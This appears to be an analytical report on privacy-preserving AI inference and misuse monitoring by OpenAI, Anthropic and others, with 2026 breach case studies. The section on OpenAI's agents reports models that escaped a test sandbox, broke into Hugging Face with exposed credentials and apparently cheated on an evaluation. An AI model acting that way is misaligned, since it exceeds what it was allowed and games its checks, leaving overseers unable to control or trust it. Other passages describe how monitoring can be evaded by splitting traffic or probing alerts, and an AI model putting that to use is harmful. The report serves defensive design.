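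In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. In September it announced a replacement, and until that was ready it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic said this was to make the transition smooth, but it meant that those customers went some weeks without the monitoring the company had called essential. Anthropic may have thought these customers unlikely to cause harm, or it may have feared losing them.

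### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already offered zero data retention to eligible business customers, with automated checks that judged each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed an addition, Private Safety Processing, which looks across related interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the following procedure:

1. The customer sends a request, and the existing checks examine it as before.
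2. The prompt and answer remain on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
3. Automated systems read related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.
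4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short report that contains only a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report such material.

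The signal's fixed format protects customers the way Lampson's standard bill did. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, a signal could take 32 forms and carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Even a faulty or malicious reviewing program could therefore reveal very little of a contract unless it sent many signals. But OpenAI would also have only those 5 bits to use in deciding whether to suspend a customer.

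#### Where the review runs

OpenAI's promise concerns its personnel, but its reviewing software still needs readable text, whoever holds the storage keys. If that software runs in an attested enclave, the customer can verify the program before releasing the key. On an ordinary server, the customer depends on OpenAI's internal controls to keep staff and intruders away from the text.

The August preview does not mention enclaves or attestation. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, the month it began rolling out the system. As publicly described, Private Safety Processing restricts what staff may see, with no stated way for customers to verify the restriction through hardware.

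OpenAI's engineers have considered a stronger version. Sai Deep Tetali leads the company's Private Stack team, which builds this kind of infrastructure. The abstract of his conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists confidential computing and remote attestation among the technologies that could support safety guardrails "without making routine human access the default". But the talk explores possible architectures, and its abstract does not say which of them OpenAI's product uses.

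### Private Inference

A separate OpenAI product, Private Inference, does use confidential computing. OpenAI introduced it at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced tests with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The product is still an alpha, an early test version. OpenAI has set no date for general release and is still acquiring the confidential-computing capacity for a larger release.

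OpenAI sells a package called Private Intelligence, made up of Private Inference and Private Safety Processing. Private Inference protects data while the model processes a prompt and generates an answer, and Private Safety Processing protects it during the later review of many such exchanges. A customer with only Private Safety Processing would still be sending prompts to a model on servers that OpenAI could in principle read.

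OpenAI has not published where the safety checks sit relative to the enclave. When the tests began, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that the company had not disclosed the technical implementation, the participating customers, the launch date or the price. According to an OpenAI job advertisement, engineers on the private computing team will build tools for trusted execution environments and "integrate with safety and integrity infrastructure". The private computing tools are therefore meant to connect to the safety systems, but the advertisement doesn't describe how.

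The privacy claim itself narrows the possibilities. Any classifier that reads prompts, answers or past requests would have to run in an attested environment or on the customer's side. One workable arrangement would be this:

1. The model's enclave encrypts a record of each exchange and writes it to the customer's storage.
2. A second enclave, which runs only the reviewing program, sends its attestation report to the customer's key service.
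3. The key service checks the measurement and releases the storage key.
4. The second enclave reads the history and sends out a category and a severity, and nothing else.

Each of these steps uses a technique that others have published, such as the key release in NVIDIA's reference architecture. OpenAI may have chosen a different arrangement. The one described here would let the customer confirm that the reviewing program had no other way to send data out, and let OpenAI confirm that the customer hadn't replaced it with a program that never raised an alert.

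The exception for child abuse images would be harder to operate under Private Inference. A person can review a flagged image only if it leaves the enclave in readable form, so the enclave would need an approved way to release customer content. Customers would want to know what could trigger a release, since a loosely written rule might release much more than the law requires.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

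Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's replacement for its own 30-day storage. The company announced it in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta to eligible organisations on 23 November. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that business customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers for the Mythos and Fable models, but can now keep them with their own cloud provider.

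The customer supplies storage in its own cloud account and sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. After each exchange, Anthropic's service writes an encrypted record there and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The cloud service then runs Anthropic software that carries out what Metz describes as occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software checks a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The ordinary real-time safeguards, including the output filter, continue to run alongside these scans.

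When a scan finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not the original text. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives its own alert but can't open the data behind it. The customer must therefore staff these reviews. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer is now responsible for the queue of alerts.

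Reports differ on how easily the customer can do this review. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both could be true if the team uses the identifiers to look up its own copies of the conversations. In that case, a customer without its own logs would have trouble judging an alert. Anthropic may have protected the records partly because they contain the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use for training.

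Anthropic's announcement bases the privacy claim for EFS on who owns the storage, who holds the keys and who reviews the alerts. It does not mention enclaves or attestation, so EFS as described is not an enclave system. Anthropic's machines still process each prompt in readable form when the model answers it. Zero retention therefore means that Anthropic keeps no copy afterwards, whereas a confidential service would also prevent it from reading the prompt in the first place. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes both the OpenAI and Anthropic systems as a move from promising not to look to being architecturally unable to look. This is a fair description of what Private Inference is meant to do, but it overstates what EFS does.

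#### Coverage and control

Protection depends on the platform and the feature. At the November launch, EFS worked on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google services, the cloud provider is legally the data processor, and customers must consult that provider's documents. On Anthropic's platform, according to Exame, EFS covers ordinary requests to the model but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or managed agent sessions, which other features store separately, so an organisation's most sensitive files could be stored outside its own account.

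Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Anthropic told Metz that it expects this cost to be "immaterial", which is plausible for short requests. A company that sends a million 10-kilobyte requests a day would hold about 300 gigabytes at any time, which is little for a large company. Agents that read whole code repositories would produce far more data.

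The customer can also obstruct the monitoring, because whoever controls the keys and the storage account can normally revoke the keys or delete the records. Anthropic could detect deleted or altered records by keeping a hash of each record and checking that the stored records still match. A hash of a long, unpredictable text reveals almost nothing about it. The announcement does not describe such a check, or what happens to a customer's service if the scans can no longer read its records.

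Separate storage also makes it harder to detect an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. Someone with stolen passwords from three companies could send a third of the requests through each, leaving each company with a third of the evidence. When the provider held all the records, it could search them together. Now it has to rely on alerts and other metadata, which will help only if at least one company's share is suspicious enough to trigger an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but they don't explain in their announcements how this works when the accounts belong to different organisations.

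### Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere

Apple, Google and Meta were running AI models in confidential services for consumers before OpenAI began its tests. Their services differ in how much outsiders can check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and lists the measurements in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements are in the log. This lets researchers inspect the software that handles users' requests. They still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple designs both the servers and the devices that check them. Meta's Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp, uses confidential virtual machines and has an outside company keep the log of approved software. Unmeasured settings can still bypass such a log, which is the weakness that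 Trail of Bits stressed in its audit.

Google's Private AI Compute runs on the company's own AI chips, and Google had the security firm NCC Group review the system. A private review can go deeper than an outsider's, but other researchers can't repeat it on the next version of the software. Cohere sells dedicated hosting to businesses under the name Model Vault. The design in Cohere's primer extends the measurement to the software that runs the model, so a customer could check that software too.

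Apple's design requires Apple's own chips and devices, so other companies can study it but can't adopt it as it stands. OpenPCC, an open-source project from the start-up Confident Security, offers a similar design that other companies can run and inspect without depending on Apple's products. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer of the processors.

Apple and Meta do not include output filtering among the properties they promise to prove about their services. Apple's stated requirements include keeping no data after a request, giving staff no privileged access and letting outsiders verify the software, and Meta's are similar. Filters may well be running in these services, and a researcher could look for one in Apple's published software. But a user who receives a valid attestation report learns nothing about a filter unless the company has said which part of the measured software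 is the filter.

This omission matters less for a service that summarises messages than for one that offers a frontier model. Apple and Meta mostly use their services for tasks such as rewriting text, and their models would be of limited help to a hacker. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to offer similar privacy with models that can find and exploit software flaws, so they can't leave out the monitoring as easily. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things that users still have to trust, along with the hardware manufacturer and the companies that carry the traffic.

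### Whether privacy and safety improve together

Tetali argues that technical limits on access to users' data can improve both privacy and safety, and that outsiders can audit these limits in a way that they can't audit a policy. He disputes the usual view that a provider has to trade privacy against safety, which assumes that safety requires broad access to users' data and that privacy requires giving up useful safeguards. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

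The answer depends on what the new systems replace.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | Looks across requests | Who can review flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with separate checks | Nowhere at the provider, apart from legal exceptions | No | Nobody at the provider, apart from legal exceptions |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Yes | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
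| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer agrees |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer |

Compared with plain zero data retention, both new systems should improve safety, because they can notice patterns that separate checks miss. They also reduce privacy somewhat, since a 30-day history now exists where there may have been none, and a thief could try to steal the customer's copy or a court could demand it. Compared with the 30-day rule, they improve privacy, but the provider can no longer read a flagged conversation to decide whether it is misuse. Neither comparison shows a clear gain in both safety and privacy. The strongest argument for such a gain is that a bank that would have rejected the 30-day rule and stayed with an unmonitored service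 may adopt monitoring on these terms, and imperfect monitoring is better than none.

#### False alarms

A provider that sees only an alert's category and severity can't tell whether the alert is mistaken. Most alerts may be mistaken, because misuse is rare. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI's preview gave few details about how the system would handle mistaken alerts.

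OpenAI replies that customers can investigate with their own records and share content if they want to appeal. This is reasonable for a software company whose code review looked like an attack, but much less useful to a law firm whose flagged conversation contains a client's privileged documents, because the firm may not be free to show them to anyone. The customers who most need the privacy are therefore the least able to appeal. An appeal inside an enclave could serve them better, with a slower and more capable classifier rereading the flagged text and sending out only a revised verdict. This would correct some errors, but not those that both classifiers make.

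Correcting the classifier is also harder without the flagged text. Anthropic says it doesn't use EFS customers' data to train its models or classifiers. Customers can still report that a certain category produces many false alarms, which would at least help Anthropic know where to look.

#### When the customer is the problem

The customer is often the best judge of an alert because it knows things Anthropic does not, such as whether it hired someone to test its network. It also has good reason to act against a thief using its passwords, a dishonest employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found that customers in regulated industries wanted their own people to handle alerts, since their teams already had the training and clearance. But an organisation that is misusing the model can dismiss alerts about its own activity.

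Suppose a provider's scans produce 200 alerts, of which 180 are false alarms. Of the 20 real alerts, 15 concern thieves, employees or agents, and 5 concern organisations that are misusing the model themselves. If the other customers all investigate competently and tell the truth, the provider receives 15 confirmations and 185 denials. Five of the denials are lies, but the provider can't tell them from the 180 honest ones. If it believes every denial, the five organisations carry on, and if it suspends every customer that denied an alert, it punishes 36 innocent customers for each guilty one.

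Customer review is still valuable in this example because it resolves three-quarters of the real cases without anyone at the provider reading the text. The unresolved cases are probably the most dangerous, however, since an organisation can put more people and money into an attack than a lone employee can. A provider can reduce the number of these cases by screening customers carefully. Both companies limit their systems to eligible organisations, and a regulated bank with a reputation to protect is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous account holder. However, a front company would try to look like an ordinary business.

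The providers keep some independent power to act. OpenAI can act on its signal without the customer's agreement, and Anthropic gets its own alert whatever the customer reports. Several severe signals from one organisation, each followed by a denial, would be suspicious. Either provider could then make further access conditional on the customer sharing the flagged content, or letting an outside auditor examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Neither company's announcement discusses customers that lie about their alerts, so it is unclear whether either intends to do this.

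### Designs without published test results

Almost everything known about these monitoring systems comes from the companies that built them. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the result of a red-team exercise. The evidence on output classifiers is stronger, because Anthropic has published figures and the AI Security Institute has tested the systems from outside.

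Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe took part in a private evaluation of EFS before the beta, and Anthropic's announcement quotes many satisfied customers. Most of them praise their control over their logs and keys, which they are well placed to judge. They are much less able to judge whether the scans catch attackers, because a customer that receives no alerts can't tell whether it had no attackers or the scans missed them.

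Customers could learn more than under the 30-day rule because they now receive the alerts. With the provider's permission, a bank's security team could stage a harmless imitation of an attack, spread over several accounts and weeks, and see whether a Safety Case appeared. If the exercises resembled real attacks, thirty without a miss would put the miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. An attacker with their own account could run the same exercise and learn which patterns produce no alert.

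## Breaches and agent incidents in 2026

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested many widely used AI services for leaks. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that a team led by HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web links and fake keys that no legitimate system would use. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew someone had read the prompt it came from.

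At least three companies that host AI models leaked prompts and learned of it only when Dragos told them, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In the worst case, thieves took about 200 fake keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Some of the prompts leaked from the other two companies had been sent with a zero-data-retention setting.

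OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such companies, removed three of them and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's connection for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three, and other accounts conflict. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter links to security notices from those same three companies, so the press may have mistaken them for the ones removed. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) says the three were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala, which sells only enclave-based inference, is named in both accounts.

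### Phala: a developer mode left on

Phala's service is supposed to keep prompts inside a confidential virtual machine, so customers can verify its promise not to retain them. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The intruder also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave does not protect. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

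According to ENTER.CO's summary of Phala's account, an attacker compromised a server that handled OpenRouter's requests to one DeepSeek model. The compromise occurred on 21 and 22 October and may have continued until 8 November. The attacker obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The bypass mode comes from Miller and isn't in ENTER.CO's summary. The two accounts are compatible, since Miller cites a more detailed report by Phala for the dashboard breach. Phala said it was strengthening its controls and advised affected users to replace any secrets in their prompts.

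Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a developer mode. Engineers need such a mode while they build a service, because the normal checks would reject every unfinished version. It is easy to overlook in production because the service still answers requests as usual.

A user who connects directly to an enclave can refuse to send a prompt if attestation fails, but one who goes through an intermediary usually has to rely on the intermediary to check. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic but sent it none after 11 November. Over the preceding month, the daily total had ranged from about 40 to 75 billion tokens, according to Miller.

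Phala had already had a different breach in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) explains that a flaw in a management interface let someone change customers' confidential virtual machines without permission. The attacker added a start-up script that may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. The interface let the attacker change what ran inside the machines, so they did not have to break the memory encryption. Phala fixed the flaw the day it identified the problem and told affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

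### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

NEAR AI also sells enclave-based inference. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the company's breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models. An intruder used the flaw to run code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have read requests while the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

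The intruder reached other systems from that server. NEAR AI confirmed the loss of names, email addresses and some plan and balance details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that did not run in an enclave. Logs exposed two customers' access keys. The company found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

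NEAR AI replaced the affected credentials, patched SGLang on all its inference servers and took the old chat service offline. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes NEAR AI's promise to treat the surrounding software "with the same rigor as the enclave itself".

Miller agrees with the company about the cause and adds that NEAR AI's settings never included a password for SGLang's administrative functions, which should require one. The company's proxy was supposed to keep outsiders away from those functions, but according to Miller, a second flaw let a request through.

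Attestation could not have shown that the setting was weak, because it only identifies the software a server is running. The setting was in NEAR AI's public configuration files, so a careful client could have confirmed that the server was running exactly the published software and still sent a prompt to it with the weak setting in place.

Attestation records are more useful after a breach. Miller describes public logs of attestation reports and code changes that let anyone check later what ran on a given day. With such logs, a customer can work out whether a prompt went to a vulnerable server and refuse any server that still reports the old measurement. Without attestation, the customer would have to take the company's word on both points.

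An output filter would not have stopped this theft, because the intruder could read requests directly on the server. A filter in the same enclave might add some risk, since it is another program that processes untrusted text and could have flaws.

### Venice: an answer encrypted for the wrong reader

Venice resells access to models that other companies run, and offers end-to-end encryption between the customer and the enclave. In November the security researcher KTibow reported that an intermediary could defeat this encryption. The enclave encrypts its answer with a key that arrives with the request. Miller explains that this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, in a section that Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or an attacker who had broken into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answer. KTibow argued that the weakness could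 also expose the rest of the conversation.

KTibow reported a design weakness, not a theft. The claim comes from KTibow and Miller, and there is no incident report from Venice to compare it with, though Miller cites Venice's technical documentation as a source for the rewriting.

The attestation report could be entirely accurate while this happened. The approved software would be running in a genuine enclave and would encrypt the answer correctly, but for the wrong person. An output filter would also release the answer, because it checks the text and not the recipient. A designer can close the gap by putting the reply key inside the encrypted part of the request, where an intermediary can't replace it, or by having the client and the enclave agree on a session key directly.

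### What the audits caught and missed

Outside reviewers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August its reviews noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September they noted that only the proxy protected those functions. The reviews missed that one function could run code and that the proxy could let an outsider through, the two flaws that made this dangerous. Miller quotes teemoon's admission that its audits "recorded the open door" and missed the rest.

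Even the partial finding would have been enough if NEAR AI had acted on it, since setting a password is much easier than finding the other two flaws. Volunteers can report problems they find in public code, but no one is obliged to respond.

Four volunteer reviews between March and November, including one by Miller, all examined the same code and missed the flaw in Venice's design. This may be because enclave audits tend to start by checking whether the approved software is running, and a reviewer can do that fully without looking at what an intermediary changes in transit.

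Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) covered parts of the open-source system on which Phala and NEAR AI build their enclaves. Two consultants reviewed specific versions of the code between 26 May and 13 June 2025, so they could not have found a password missing from NEAR AI's settings in 2026. Miller also knows of no private-inference provider whose bug bounty covers this software.

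Professional auditors find similar gaps. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an insider at Meta could have used an unmeasured setting to load malicious code and log every message. Meta now restricts what those settings may contain. The auditors' rule is to measure everything an enclave loads or treat it as hostile, and Phala's June breach shows why.

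### When the output is an action

The output filters described so far read text on its way to a user. A model that can use tools also acts on other systems. It writes a tool call, such as an instruction to open a web page or change a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues. An agent is a model that works through a task this way, and it may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes its final answer.

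Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer list. The agent makes 200 tool calls and then writes, "The list is ready." The classifier gives this sentence a score of 0.01, so the filter releases it. If the 140th call sent the list to an outside server, the data left before the filter checked any text.

Opening a web page can also leak data, because the server sees the address the agent requested. Dragos's test relied on this, since a visit to one of its links showed that someone had read the prompt. A 256-bit key written as 64 hexadecimal characters fits easily into one address, so limiting how much data a model can hide in its wording achieves little if the model can open any page.

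### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave several models, some of them unreleased, a cybersecurity problem in a test environment. Information Age's *OpenAI rogue AI claims another victim* reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a program for storing software packages and reached a neighbouring internal platform that had internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test answers from its production systems. Hugging Face said the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and consisted of thousands of small automated decisions.

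The agents also used credentials that had already been exposed to access four accounts on other public services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. An agent also used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to anyone on the internet. The agents did all of this through tool calls, which a filter on their final answers would not have examined.

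Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI said that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' alignment and published their own report.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which suggests that they were not in place during the test. An attack is also easier to recognise afterwards, when investigators know which records to examine.

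OpenAI responded by building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening control of model weights. It also put more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning. Its plan includes regular automated security testing and a more centralized process for handling incidents.

#### Sandboxes and enclaves

The accounts of the July incident describe failures of a sandbox, which protects other systems from the program inside it, and of network limits. They do not describe the failure of an enclave, which protects a program from the machine it runs on, so the incident does not show that anyone defeated an enclave's hardware.

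The distinction still matters for a service that runs agents in enclaves. An agent with an open internet connection could attack another company from inside a perfectly secure enclave, and the host's staff would be less able to see what it was doing. Such a service therefore needs limits that work without human monitoring.

### A permission and a check for every route out

The incidents suggest treating each route out of the enclave separately, with a permission that determines whether the route is open for a given task and a check that examines what passes through it. The table shows one way to apply both.

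| Route out | Case from 2026 | Permission | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the user | Venice's intermediary could redirect it | Only to a key protected by the client's encryption | Output classifier |
| Network request | OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face | No addresses except those the task needs | Inspect the address and contents before sending |
| File change or outside storage | OpenAI's agents stored data in someone else's account | Named folders and accounts only | Scan the contents and limit the size |
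| Message to another agent | None of these cases | Only agents on the same task | Monitor the messages |
| Log | Two NEAR AI customers' keys were exposed | Fixed fields, with no copied prompts | Search for keys and passwords |
| Error message | None of these cases | A short list of codes | Block any text from the request |
| Update or management command | An attacker changed Phala's virtual machines | Approval by more than one person | Require a new approved measurement before releasing keys |
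| Transfer to another provider | Novita misrouted requests | Providers the customer has accepted | Verify the next server's attestation |

Logs and error messages are easy to overlook because engineers write them for their own use. An error message often includes the input that caused the error, which may be part of a customer's prompt. A code such as "error 17" is less informative but can't include any of the prompt.

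Together AI and Novita, two of the companies that published notices after the Dragos report, lost control of prompts without any model writing a suspicious answer. ENTER.CO reports that a coding agent at Together AI exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. Incorrect settings at Novita sent some requests to the model developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November. Encrypting requests to an attested enclave's key could have prevented the Novita leak, because MiniMax's ordinary servers could not have decrypted them. It would have prevented the Together AI leak only if the company had kept no readable samples outside the enclave.

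Security checks can themselves leak data from requests. MiniMax's security monitoring copied links from some forwarded requests into its logs and automatically visited some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. The anoni.net community reports that MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. A filter that opens links to check their safety reveals to each link's owner that someone has sent it to a model. The filter should assess the address without visiting it, or ask the user first.

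In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal program and a neighbouring platform. An agent that can talk to one internal server can potentially reach everything that server can, so the designer of a permission list has to restrict the server's connections as well as the agent's.

The software that enforces these limits should run outside the model's server, where neither the model nor an intruder can alter it. In an enclave-based service, a small gateway in a separate enclave could hold all the credentials for outside systems. The model's enclave would connect only to the gateway and send it each proposed action in a fixed format. The gateway would check the permission, run the classifier and carry out the action itself. The credentials would never enter the model's context, so the model could not copy them into an answer or an address.

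Checking every action has a cost that chat services don't face, because false positives accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 200 actions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The chance would still be about 10% at a rate of 0.05%, which is close to the best figure Anthropic has published for its chat classifiers. Narrow permissions reduce this problem, since an action that can't do damage may not need a classifier. A designer could let an agent freely read and edit files in its own folder and use the slower checks only for actions that reach outside the enclave.

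### How often these failures occur

A few disclosed incidents can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Two disclosed breaches could be the only two that occurred, or two of twenty.

Many breaches probably stay hidden. All three companies in the Dragos study were unaware of their breaches. The test could also detect only thieves who used the bait keys, so it would have missed anyone who copied prompts for the business secrets in them and ignored the keys. In the worst case, the thieves took prompts only during a few short periods, which a smaller test could easily have missed. OpenRouter says some affected providers have published nothing.

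The incidents also don't show whether enclave services are more or less secure than ordinary ones. Miller points out that enclave providers carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day, yet Phala was apparently one of the three companies OpenRouter removed. One company is too small a sample for a comparison. Providers that publish their code and attestation records make their mistakes easier to find, so a longer list of known flaws may partly reflect greater openness.

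The Hugging Face incident is also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. It began in an internal test in which the agents were working on a hacking problem, and customers' agents usually have different tasks, tools and safeguards. The incident does show that a capable model can get past the network limits its developer has set.

OpenRouter plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously. It could begin to estimate a leak rate by publishing how many test prompts it sent to each provider and how many led to an attempted login. If a provider received 10,000 such prompts over a year and nobody tried the fake keys in them, it would be unlikely that more than about 0.03% of its prompts had leaked, assuming thieves took prompts at random and tried every key they found.
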